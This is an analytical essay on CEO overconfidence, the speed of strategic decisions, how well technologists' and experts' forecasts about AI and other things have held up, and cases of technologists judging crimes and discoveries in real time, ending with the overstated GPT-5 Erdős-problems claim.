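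In Stanford Graduate School of Business's *Executive Hubris Distorts Investment Decisions*, Malmendier argues that this behaviour is a much more accurate sign of overconfidence than boasting to the media or investors, which "could all be show". An executive who sounds certain in public may privately have doubts, so the results for option holders may not apply to everyone who makes bold statements.

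### Investment and acquisitions

Malmendier and Tate studied 477 large American companies from 1980 to 1994. When the chief executive was overconfident by their measure, the company's investment depended more on how much cash it was generating, especially if it would otherwise have had to raise money by selling shares. They think this is because overconfident executives expect too much from their projects and believe outside investors undervalue the company.

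Suppose a chief executive thinks her company's shares are worth $100 each, but they trade at $70. She is considering a project that would cost $70 million and expects it to return $90 million. She will go ahead if the company has the cash, but not if it would have to sell a million new shares, because she thinks it would be giving up $100 million of shares for a $90 million project. If she is right about the project, the company misses a $20 million gain when she refuses. If the project will really return only $60 million, the company loses $10 million when it has the cash and she goes ahead.

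Overconfidence can cause similar trouble in acquisitions, since a buyer who overrates what she can do with another company will pay too much for it. *What Is CEO Overconfidence?* (Kaplan, Sorensen and Zakolyukina, 2020) cites a later study by Malmendier and Tate, which found that overconfident chief executives were more likely to make acquisitions that destroyed value, particularly when they bought into a different line of business.

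### Patents and risky research

Other studies that used stock options to measure overconfidence found a more favourable pattern for innovation. Galasso and Simcoe (2011) linked overconfident chief executives to more patents and more citations of those patents, a rough measure of an invention's importance. Hirshleifer, Low and Teoh (2012) found a similar link, chiefly in innovative industries.

One possible reason is that overconfidence offsets excessive caution. Suppose a research project will return five times its cost if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. With a 30% chance of success, it returns 1.5 times its cost on average, but a cautious executive may refuse it because it will probably fail. If overconfidence makes her think the chance is 50%, she may approve it. But she may also approve a project with a 15% chance of success, which returns only three-quarters of its cost on average.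 Overconfidence is therefore most likely to help in an industry with many good but risky projects.

The causation could also run the other way. A chief executive who knows that her engineers have made a promising discovery has good reason to keep her stock options, and the patents will follow whether or not she is overconfident. Such inside knowledge is a less convincing explanation for the bad acquisitions.

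The measure also has a survivorship problem. It can classify a chief executive as overconfident only if her company's share price has risen a long way. A chief executive whose bold bets have ruined the share price has no valuable options to keep, however confident she is, so the measure may miss some of the overconfident leaders who did the most damage.

Even if overconfidence leads to more inventions, it probably does so by making people try more projects. It does not make their predictions more accurate. A founder who thinks a project has a 50% chance of success when it has a 30% chance may be right to start it, but anyone relying on estimates like hers will be disappointed more often than they expect.

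### What the options measure captures

Chief executives may hold options for reasons other than overconfidence, such as deferring tax or because their board forbids them to sell. Some also protect themselves with other financial contracts, so they bear less risk than they seem to. Bayat, in *Does CEOs holding of vested options measure overconfidence*, followed chief executives as they moved between companies and found that company and market conditions explained much of their behaviour. Bayat therefore rejects repeatedly holding valuable options as a measure of overconfidence, since a personality trait should move with the person.

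Kaplan and colleagues used interviews by ghSMART, a consulting firm that had spent about four hours with each of more than 2,600 candidates for management jobs and rated them on 30 characteristics. The researchers identified 67 candidates who had run public companies, of whom only nine were overconfident by the options measure.

Those nine had significantly lower ratings on ten of the 28 characteristics the researchers could compare, including analytical skill, listening, openness to criticism and creativity. This is more than chance would normally produce, but the ratings tended to rise and fall together, so the results are closer to one finding about general ability than to ten separate ones. With only nine people, a few unusual individuals could also have made a large difference. ghSMART did not rate overconfidence, so the researchers could not check the measure of it directly.

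Some of the results fit the usual picture of an overconfident person, who listens badly and dislikes criticism, but others do not. Earlier research had suggested that overconfident people would be decisive and calm under stress, but the nine option holders had lower ratings for moving fast and staying calm under pressure. Their low ratings for creativity also seem inconsistent with the patent studies, although a chief executive can fund inventions without being inventive herself.

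The low ability ratings may mean that the options measure simply picks out less able people, who might hold options too long by mistake. Kaplan and colleagues found that companies with less able chief executives also tied their investment more closely to cash flow. But holding options still predicted this pattern after the researchers allowed for ability, so the measure seems to capture something besides ability. Kaplan and colleagues (2021) added a second options measure in a revision of the paper, which gave similar but weaker results.

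In 216 quarterly observations of 31 chief executives, those whose companies had publicly forecast higher earnings than they achieved also tended to have lower ability ratings. Giving a single figure instead of a range, which may be a sign of overprecision, had no consistent relationship with the ratings. This is another reason not to treat the different forms of overconfidence as one trait.

Larger reviews have not produced a simple answer. Burkhard, Sirén and colleagues combined 199 studies in *Nothing Ventured, Nothing Gained* and concluded that overconfidence affects a company's performance partly through strategic risk-taking. Another meta-analysis, *CEO overconfidence and firm performance*, found that the relationship is stronger in cultures that value assertiveness and tolerate uncertainty. If the effect depends on which risks a company takes and where, the average across studies is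 a poor guide to any particular founder.

### How fast companies decided

Deciding quickly is a different trait from overconfidence. *Personal and Structural Determinants of the Pace of Strategic Decision-Making* (Wally and Baum, 1994), a study of 151 companies, found that companies decided faster when their chief executives had greater cognitive ability, relied more on intuition, tolerated more risk and had a stronger tendency to act. The option holders in the interview study, by contrast, had low ratings for both ability and speed.

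The most influential research on fast decisions is *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments* (Eisenhardt, 1989), a study of eight microcomputer companies in 1984 and 1985. Eisenhardt wanted to learn how some top teams decided much faster than others. Her group interviewed every member of each team about one or two major decisions, such as whether to develop a new product. They timed each decision from the first deliberate step, such as scheduling a meeting, until the company committed to act. The company names in the table are pseudonyms.

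| Company | Months to decide | Options considered | Sales trend, 1983–84 | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zap | 3 | 4 | Up | Sales rose 50% |
| Forefront | 2 | 3 | Up | Sold shares to the public |
| Promise | 4 | 3 | Up | Sales rose 500%, losses shrank |
| Triumph | 1.5 and 1.5 | 4 and 2 | Up | Sales rose 50%, broke even |
| Omicron | 12 and 6 | 2 and 2 | Flat | New chief executive, sales rose 50% |
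| Neutron | 12 | 2 | Flat | Went bankrupt |
| Alpha | 12 | 2 | Down | Sales fell 1%, became profitable |
| Presidential | 18 | 2 | Flat | Sales fell 30% |

The fast teams often used more information than the slow ones. They tracked current figures such as orders, cash and engineering progress, some of them daily, and held an average of 2.5 meetings a week about operations, so they already knew the state of the business when a major decision came up. The slow teams also did analysis, but some of it was less useful. Omicron's executives, for instance, spent about six months preparing a forecast of technical trends.

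The fast teams also tended to consider more options, and they considered them at the same time. When Zap was running short of cash, it negotiated with several possible partners while exploring bank loans, venture capital and a public share offering. When its preferred partner withdrew, it made a deal with its second choice. Presidential spent nine months on one product option, and when that collapsed it needed another five months to find an alternative.

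Eisenhardt suggests that comparing options makes their strengths and weaknesses easier to see. It may also reduce the commitment effect, because people pursuing four possibilities are less invested in any one of them.

Eisenhardt found no link between fast decisions and power concentrated in the chief executive. Chief executives who decided quickly took advice from the whole team and relied especially on one or two experienced colleagues. The team tried to reach agreement. If it could not, the chief executive decided, often with the executive whose department was most affected. Triumph's executives also planned for the worst outcome, which one of them called "knowing your way out of each decision".

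The snap decisions in the study came from slow companies. Alpha's chief executive worked on one idea for most of a year, until his team rejected it shortly before an annual meeting. He then chose a different product that nobody had seriously analysed. Omicron's chief executive rejected a colleague's plan overnight and adopted a recent idea of his own that he had never discussed inside the company.

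### Does speed improve performance?

Eisenhardt concluded that deciding faster leads to better performance in rapidly changing industries, but she called the evidence "tenuous". As the table shows, sales were already rising at all four fast companies and at none of the slow ones. Success may have made decisions easier, since a growing company has more acceptable options and less to argue about. Good management could also have caused both the fast decisions and the rising sales. Omicron offers slightly better evidence, because its results improved after a new chief executive sped up its decisions. However, he made other changes too.

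Judge and Miller later tested the idea on more companies and reported in 1991 that faster decisions went with better performance only in rapidly changing industries. *Corporate Control and the Speed of Strategic Business Unit Decision Making* (Kownatzki, Walter and colleagues, 2013) reports that speed explained nearly 38% of the differences in sales growth among the new biotechnology companies in that study, and more than 42% of the differences in profitability. These are very large shares for a single factor, given how much else affects a young company's sales.

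In *Strategic decision speed and firm performance*, Baum and Wally (2003) collected data from 318 chief executives between 1996 and 2000 and found that faster decisions predicted later growth and profit. Measuring speed first makes it less likely that the later success caused the speed. A shared cause, such as an able chief executive, could still explain both, and Wally and Baum's earlier finding about cognitive ability makes this a serious possibility. Their study also used hypothetical choices, which are easier to compare than real ones but have no consequences for the person choosing.

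The most recent meta-analysis suggests a much smaller effect than the biotechnology results. Kolev, Dykes and colleagues (2025), in *Fast or Slow?*, combined 127 studies of several kinds of speed and found an average effect of 0.21 for decision speed. If this is a correlation, decision speed accounts for about 4% of the variation in performance. If speed and performance also both follow bell curves, a company that decides faster than the typical company has about a 57% chance of outperforming it too. The average effect for the speed of responding to competitors was only 0.10. Combining many studies makes these averages more precise, but it cannot remove reverse causation that the studies share.

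Survivorship bias may make fast decisions look better than they are. Kownatzki and colleagues mention two exceptions to the findings that favour speed, both involving young companies. Forbes (2005) found that new companies that decided quickly were more likely to close, and Perlow and colleagues (2002) described a start-up whose increasingly hurried decisions led to bankruptcy.

A study of whether speed helps companies needs to include the ones that fail. In an invented example, 40 of 100 fast companies fail and the rest grow by 30%, while 10 of 100 slow companies fail and the rest grow by 10%. A researcher who sees only the survivors will conclude that speed triples growth. But if each failure counts as a 100% loss, the fast companies lose 22% on average and the slow ones lose 1%. Even so, closing a hopeless business promptly can be a good decision.

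### When speed helps and when it hurts

*Deciding Fast* (Shepherd, Mooi and colleagues, 2020) examined one recent strategic decision at each of 117 British companies with 50 to 489 employees. One senior executive reported how fast the company had decided, and another rated the quality of the decision, so one person's fond memory of it could not influence both answers.

Across the whole sample, speed had no reliable relationship with quality. In rapidly changing markets, faster decisions were better when opportunities were plentiful and worse when conditions were hostile. The researchers argue that companies in markets rich in opportunities can correct their mistakes, while a single mistake in a hostile market can ruin a company. Bezos's case for deciding quickly also depends on mistakes being correctable.

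The advice to move fast when an industry is changing may not suit every company. A founder with plenty of money in a growing market may benefit from speed, while a competitor with little cash left may need to be more careful about the same technology. The study could understate the danger of speed for companies short of cash, because it did not include those that hasty decisions had already destroyed. Executives also rated the decisions after the fact, so lucky or unlucky outcomes may have influenced their ratings.

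Across the whole sample, how thoroughly a team gathered and analysed information predicted the quality of its decision much better than how fast it decided. Yang and Christensen report a similar pattern from a survey of 262 chief executives who had attended Harvard Business School. Some relied heavily on instinct, but those who set strategy in a more structured way tended to run companies that were larger and had faster employment growth. This does not establish that structure causes growth, since growing companies may also need more structure.

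Kownatzki and colleagues studied business units within five large international companies and found that the units decided faster when headquarters set clear goals and rewarded good results, but more slowly when headquarters imposed a strategy on them. The researchers attribute the faster decisions partly to trust, participation and timely feedback. Eisenhardt found something similar in much smaller companies.

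### Deciding quickly and announcing early

None of these studies supports announcing a conclusion based on a first report. The fastest decision in Eisenhardt's table took six weeks. The team that made it already had current figures on its business, compared several options, and prepared for being wrong. Someone who comments on a news story within minutes has usually done none of this, and often has no decision to make.

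Leaders can also act early without settling on one explanation. The executive facing a service outage can have her engineers undo the latest software update and move customers to a backup supplier, in case either the update or the current supplier is at fault. She has to choose between those explanations if she announces the cause.

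## How have prominent technologists' forecasts turned out?

Most of Elon Musk's predictions with a deadline have not come true on time. The leaders of AI companies have missed deadlines too, yet in the 18 months to October 2026 their forecasts about AI were closer to what happened than those of AI experts, superforecasters or the public. These results are compatible because a forecast can miss its deadline and still be more accurate than a cautious one.

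### Elon Musk's 43 dated predictions

Greenberg and Travis M. scored 43 predictions by Musk whose deadlines had passed and found that seven (16%) had come true on time. Musk wrote in 2024 that he generally aims for a date he has an even chance of meeting.

| Subject | Predictions | True on time |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla or cars | 17 | 2 |
| SpaceX | 10 | 2 |
| Neuralink, the Boring Company and Twitter/X | 6 | 1 |
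| Society | 6 | 2 |
| COVID-19, AI and other | 4 | 0 |

If each prediction had an independent 50% chance of coming true, the chance of seven or fewer hits in 43 would be about 4 in a million. But the predictions are not independent. Seventeen concern Tesla or cars, and one obstacle, such as the difficulty of making a car drive itself, could have made several of them fail.

If the 43 predictions contain only as much information as 12 independent ones, two of which came true, the chance of doing that badly at even odds is about 2%. That is still fairly strong evidence against Musk's description of his own dates. If they contain only as much information as six, one of which came true, the chance is 11% and bad luck becomes a reasonable explanation. A 95% interval for his underlying success rate runs from about 8% to 30%, but it assumes the predictions are independent, so the true uncertainty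 is larger.

The search may also have found his failures more easily than his successes, although Greenberg and Travis M. tried to look for both equally. They published a preliminary version and asked readers to send in predictions they had missed. Thousands of people saw it, but their corrections barely changed the results. Even if the search missed no failures, it would have to have missed 29 successes for his success rate to be 50%.

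The 16% figure has other limits. It counts a rocket that flew a month late the same as a product that never appeared. Nobody has scored other founders by the same method, so the figure cannot show whether Musk is worse than his peers. His predictions may also be unusually hard. Greenberg and Travis M. compare this to archery, where hitting 16% of shots could be terrible or superb depending on the target.

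They conclude that a prediction from Musk should not change anyone's mind very much, but that depends on what the listener thought before. If a listener gives a new kind of rocket a 2% chance of flying by a certain date, then learns that Musk has named that date and that such dates are met 16% of the time, the listener has good reason to raise the estimate. A 16% chance is still too low to plan on the rocket flying by then.

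### Forecasts or targets?

Musk's defenders can say that his dates are marketing, or deadlines meant to motivate his staff, rather than forecasts. A deadline can be useful even if nobody expects to meet it. Suppose a project would take 24 months at an ordinary pace, but 18 if the team aims for 12. A founder who announces 12 months will be six months late, but the project will still finish six months sooner.

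Greenberg and Travis M. reply that Musk has told people how to read his dates, and "even odds" is a forecaster's standard. Their figures also allow a rough test of the defence. If he sets aggressive targets for his companies but otherwise forecasts normally, he should do much better on events he does not control. He was right on five of 33 predictions (15%) in the first three rows of the table, which mostly concern his own businesses, and on two of ten (20%) in the last two rows. Ten predictions are too few to be conclusive, but the figures don't show the large difference we would expect if the defence were right.

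If this defence is right, Musk's missed dates are poor evidence about his private beliefs. But it wouldn't help a customer who paid for a feature because he said it would arrive within a year and is still waiting for it.

OpenAI's goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026 is a clearer case of a target. The company announced that month that it had met the goal. It later reported that in October its agents completed, without help, about 46% of their assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. OpenAI decided how many people and chips to devote to the goal, so meeting it on time is evidence of good execution as well as good foresight. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI can predict things it does not control, such as how quickly other companies will adopt its products.

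### Radiologists and computer code

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told an audience that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that scores well-known predictions, marks this one as a miss. The number of radiologists in the United States rose 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024, and there is still a shortage.

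Hinton made a claim about how well AI would read scans and drew a conclusion about jobs from it. The Ledger graded him on the conclusion, by whether demand for radiologists fell. But radiologists do more than read scans, and cheaper scan-reading can lead hospitals to order more scans, so the conclusion could be wrong even if the claim about AI was exactly right. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarizes a Knowable Magazine article from August 2026, which found that AI had changed the job but not eliminated it. A hospital that had followed Hinton's advice would now be short of staff, however well the software reads scans.

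Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months. The blogger jessicata, in *2025 in AI predictions*, judged this false as of September 2025. Readers disputed what he had meant. The forecast would be easy to meet if it covered all the code in the world, since a simple script can generate millions of useless lines. It would be harder to meet if it covered only the code that large companies put into their products, and jessicata thought AI's share of that code was probably below 90%. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies, so Amodei seems to have been wrong mainly about the date, at least for companies like his own.

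The Ledger also counts two forecasts about 2025 as misses. Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of the year, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The only hit among the Ledger's five settled forecasts came from someone outside the industry, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. He had bet that an AI would earn a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, by 2025.

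Five forecasts are far too few to give a reliable rate, so the similarity between one hit in five and Musk's 16% means little. Even if the forecasts were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 4% to 62%. The Ledger also sets out to log the "loudest" predictions, which are probably bolder than most. jessicata found that forecasts about 2025 mostly overestimated AI, and points to a similar selection effect: people who expect AI to be impressive soon are more likely to make notable predictions about the near future.

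### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

Forecasts look different when everyone in a group answers the same questions, including people with nothing bold to say. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly asks experts, superforecasters and members of the public for numerical forecasts about AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported the first results from the panel's 339 experts, who included highly cited computer scientists, economists and technical staff at AI companies. The median expert expected much slower progress than the leaders of those companies did. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts but expected slightly less progress.

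The writer Benjamin Todd, who had joined the panel, later compared its forecasts and others with what happened. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had underestimated it less. He found that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. In his view, someone who expected whatever they promised in six months to arrive in six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

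| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Median expert: 75% by 2030. Median member of the public: 50% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long it takes a person | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
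| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Superforecasters made a similar error about the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that only the top quarter of them expected AI to score 60% or more on its hard problems by 2030. Todd reports that AI reached 53% on the benchmark by the end of 2025.

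Todd made the same mistake and explained why. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last. He often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, which was a sensible hedge, but the faster trend continued. He also treated benchmark scores as if they rose by equal steps. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, just like a rise from 10% to 20%, even though it looks tiny. After that rise, adding two points at each step gives forecasts of 6%, 8% and 10%, while doubling gives 8%, 16% and 32%.

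A single acceleration in AI could have caused most of these misses, so they are closer to one large surprise than to several independent ones. They don't show that superforecasters are bad at forecasting in general. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effects on economic growth or employment by now. His own forecast for AI companies' revenue, a median of $225 billion by the end of 2026, may turn out too high.

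Some outsiders did much better than the panel. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey of 421 people that ran from November 2024 to January 2025. The median respondent predicted that AI would score 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025. The actual score was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* At least six months after the survey, Todd forecast only 32% for the end of 2026, and he was more optimistic than most of the panel. The survey's median forecast was also about right on a test of AI research skills, but 20 percentage points too low on a hacking test. The respondents chose to answer a long questionnaire about AI benchmarks, so they probably followed the field closely.

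Company leaders' forecasts are harder to judge precisely than the panel's, because leaders seldom give probabilities and some of their most important forecasts are only now falling due. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Amodei as saying that AI would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. Anthropic similarly told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI", with abilities matching or exceeding those of Nobel Prize winners in most fields, by late 2026 or early 2027, as quoted in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*

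*AI 2027*, a more detailed optimistic forecast published in April 2025, is easier to check because it gave month-by-month figures for AI progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July 2026 they raised this to about 75%. At those rates, something the scenario placed 12 months away would take 16 to 18 months. The scenario's revenue forecast was too low. Todd points out that it had the largest AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

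### The mathematics forecasts

Almost nobody expected AI to advance so quickly in mathematics. Todd describes a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would not solve a long-standing problem like the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. These are seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes in 2000. In the previous edition of the survey, the median estimate was 27 years, or about 2050, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. So the expected date moved later while AI was improving.

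AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, about 28 years before the survey's median estimate, although Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that in November AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the 167-year-old Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem. Murphy and colleagues' panel had come closer than the survey. Its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040, but a quarter of the experts put the chance below 30%. Todd had put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027.

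One surprise cannot show that a forecaster is badly calibrated, since events with a 7% chance sometimes happen. People who ruled the outcome out are harder to excuse. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said it was "likely" that AI-based "world-class mathematicians" would emerge within a year. In *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, Davis and Marcus (2025) called this "pure fantasy".

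Davis, a computer scientist, and Marcus, a psychologist and well-known critic of AI companies, had good reasons for doubt. They wrote that AI had only ever proved one theorem of middling importance by itself, in 1996. They also argued that doing well in a high-school contest takes different skills from original research, which is true of people. But they reported in the same article that two new AI systems had scored 35 out of 42 at the Olympiad, when the best of the earlier systems they listed had averaged 13. With performance changing that quickly, the record since 1996 was a weak guide to the next year, and they didn't allow for that when they wrote "pure fantasy".

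Schmidt's forecast came true about on schedule. On 19 July 2026 an AI model settled the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra question open since 1939. Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'*, reports that others had verified the result by the next morning. "World-class mathematician" is vague, and a strict judge might say that such a person does more than solve famous problems, but Schmidt was still far closer to right than the people who dismissed him.

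Marcus was wrong about mathematics in 2026, but that does not make him a poor forecaster overall. He also predicted that by the end of 2025 no single AI system would manage more than four of a list of difficult tasks he had helped to draw up, and jessicata marks that as correct. A listener who simply sided with the sceptic, or with the executive, would have been wrong about one of these forecasts.

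Sceptics can also avoid being proved wrong by changing the test. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues in computer science would have said it was time to panic if AI solved Millennium problems. He complains that some people now say nobody ever doubted AI could do such things, and pick a new feat to wait for. A founder who moves a launch date back every year avoids being wrong in a similar way. A written criterion and a deadline would make both kinds of change visible.

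### Missing the date but beating the outsiders

A leader can be right about how a technology will develop, wrong about when, and still more accurate than a careful outsider. In the invented example below, a leader says a product is six months away, while an outsider gives it only an even chance of arriving within five years. The product arrives after 12 months. The last two columns give the squared errors that make up the Brier score, so lower is better.

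| Will it arrive within... | Leader's probability | Outsider's probability | Leader's error | Outsider's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months? | 80% | 2% | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| 18 months? | 95% | 10% | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| 5 years? | 99% | 50% | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Average | | | 0.21 | 0.35 |

The leader loses badly on the first question and wins clearly on the other two. The first row of the table covers only whether she met her own deadline. Greenberg and Travis M.'s count of Musk's predictions and most of the Ledger's verdicts check only this, while Todd's comparison comes closer to using the whole table. This difference explains much of why the scorecards seem to disagree.

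If the product hasn't arrived after five years, the leader loses her advantage, with an average error of 0.84 compared with the outsider's 0.09. If every product she promises either arrives after 12 months or fails to arrive within five years, then with these probabilities she will beat the outsider over the long run only if more than about 84% of them arrive. Confidence that makes forecasts more accurate when a field is moving fast can therefore reduce their accuracy by much more when the field stalls.

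AI advanced quickly in the period Todd studied, which favored anyone inclined to predict early dates. Company leaders may also have known more than outsiders, since they could see results from unreleased models. Eighteen months of rapid progress cannot distinguish between these explanations, because optimists would come out ahead under either one. A slowdown would be a better test, because leaders with inside knowledge should push their dates back before outsiders notice it.

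Which error does more harm depends on what the listener is deciding. A company signing a contract that depends on an AI product being ready in six months needs the date to be right, and would have done better to listen to the outsider. A student choosing a career, or a government deciding whether to prepare for the technology, would have lost more by trusting the outsider, who gave even odds over five years.

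### Were outsiders always too slow?

Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked an earlier survey in which AI researchers gave dates by which they thought various milestones had a 50% chance of being reached. Their dates were too early for six milestones and too late for six, as one would hope from 50% estimates. Older forecasts like these do not show that experts habitually underestimate technology.

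In a larger study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts in 2022 to make forecasts about several technologies and risks. By mid-2025 it could score their answers to 38 short-term questions. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Both underestimated progress in AI and overestimated improvements in climate technology, so shifting every forecast a few years earlier or later would have helped with one technology and hurt with the other.

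Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many of the questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, so the result is weaker evidence about technologies that may suddenly speed up. Still, a technologist's forecast adds information only if it is more accurate than extending the existing trend, and scorecards of famous predictions rarely make that comparison.

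By 2026, technologists' forecasts could also be compared with those of AI systems, which roughly matched top human forecasters. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found no statistically significant difference between several systems and superforecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, describes a summer tournament in which ten professionals finished ahead of a team of the ten best AI systems, though not by a significant margin. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that many of the ForecastBench questions can be answered from sports or climate records, whereas its clients ask about novel situations. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI has caught up on traditional questions but says researchers still need to learn how well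 its success carries over to other kinds.

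## What happens when technologists pass judgement on events as they unfold?

Some technologists have named the wrong culprit for a crime or announced a discovery that had not happened. Others saw the danger of COVID-19 while many people were still dismissing it as a joke. The five cases below are well known partly because of how they turned out, so they cannot show how often such judgements are right, but they do show how people go wrong and who admits it afterwards.

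### The killing of Bob Lee

Bob Lee, the founder of the payment service Cash App, died after being stabbed in downtown San Francisco early on 4 April 2023. *Stabbing death of tech executive unleashes torrent of anger* (Weiss, 2023) described the reaction the next day, when police had made no arrests and released no details about a suspect.

Musk wrote on Twitter that violent crime in the city was "horrific" and that attackers were often released immediately. He asked the district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, whether the city was taking stronger action against repeat violent offenders. Readers would naturally have assumed that a repeat offender had killed Lee, though Musk never said so. The venture capitalist David Sacks was more explicit in remarks replayed in Bloomberg's podcast episode *Bob Lee Part 5* (2026). "We don't know exactly what happened yet," he said, but he would "bet dollars to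 dimes" that the case resembled one in Los Angeles, in which a "psychotic homeless person" had stabbed a young woman for no reason.

Someone who stakes a dollar to win a dime has to be right ten times in eleven to break even. Taken literally, then, Sacks was at least 91% sure. He was using a figure of speech and may have meant only "very likely", but the base rate gave him little support even for that. According to federal figures quoted by the blog Crime in America, someone the victim knew committed 56% of murders of men in one recent year, and a stranger committed 21%. In about a third of cases the relationship was unknown. (The shares add up to more than 100%, so they are only a rough guide.)

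If we leave out the unknown cases, strangers committed about 27% of these murders. Raising that probability to 91% would require the known facts to be about 27 times as likely if a stranger killed Lee as if an acquaintance did. Even if every unknown killer was a stranger, the ratio would have to be about ten. A stabbing downtown at half past two in the morning does make a stranger more likely, but acquaintances also quarrel late at night. Sacks's guess was also more specific than "a stranger", since it included the attacker's circumstances and state of mind.

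Musk was responding to a tweet by Jake Shields, a former professional fighter who called himself a good friend of Lee's and described the killing as an apparently random attack. Shields told The Daily Beast that he was almost certain of this because nobody had anything bad to say about Lee. Musk's question about city policy, posed to his enormous audience, was therefore based on a guess. An anonymous police source told Bloomberg that plenty of officers also believed a homeless man had done it, because someone had tweeted it. Anyone who then heard the theory from an officer might have taken it as confirmation, even though the officer was repeating the same guess.

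According to that source, investigators had compiled a profile of their suspect just over 48 hours after the stabbing but kept it secret while they gathered evidence. On 13 April they announced the arrest of Nima Momeni, a tech worker who knew Lee, Taylor (2023) reported in *San Francisco DA slams Elon Musk's 'reckless and irresponsible' tweet*. A jury later convicted him of second-degree murder, and in November 2026 he was sentenced to 16 years to life, according to Solinsky Duryea (2026) in *Bob Lee's killer, Nima Momeni, gets 16 years to life*.

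After the arrest, Shields said that it made no difference to the city's crime problem. He had a point, since one killing is weak evidence about crime in a whole city, but the evidence would have been weak even if a stranger had killed Lee. Anyone who would have counted a random attack as evidence of a crime wave should have become slightly less sure of one on learning that the attack wasn't random.

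### The Brown University shooting

On 13 December 2025 a gunman killed two students and wounded nine other people at Brown University in Rhode Island, then escaped. Two days later an account on X posted a student's name and photograph beside a police picture of the suspect, according to PolitiFact. Other users claimed that the student's walk matched the suspect's and noticed that university web pages mentioning him had disappeared.

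Shaun Maguire, a partner at the investment firm Sequoia Capital, claimed that the student was "very likely" the shooter, Axios reported in *Influencers play detective — and unleash chaos* (2025). The accusation was false. The day after Maguire's post, the authorities identified a different man, Claudio Neves Valente, a 48-year-old Portuguese national who had once studied at Brown (The National, 2025).

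A resemblance to a police picture is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose one man in 100 could pass for the person in the picture. On a campus with 5,000 men, about 50 would match, so based on resemblance alone, each would have at most a 2% chance of being the gunman.

The missing web pages added almost nothing. The Nation reports that Brown removed information about the student to protect him from people spreading his personal details online. A university might well do that for any student facing a public accusation, guilty or innocent, which makes the likelihood ratio close to one. If this is what happened, the accusation created the very evidence that people then used to support it. (PolitiFact notes that it is unclear when the pages came down.)

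Members of the public can still help solve a crime. Fortune (2025) reports that surveillance technology and, apparently, a tip from a Reddit user helped investigators trace Neves Valente. Unlike a public accusation, a tip goes to people who can check it first.

### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed a large number of difficult problems, many of them still unsolved. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, posted that the company's GPT-5 model had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs a website listing the problems, called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation" (Fortune, 2025). GPT-5 had found published papers that already solved those 10 problems.

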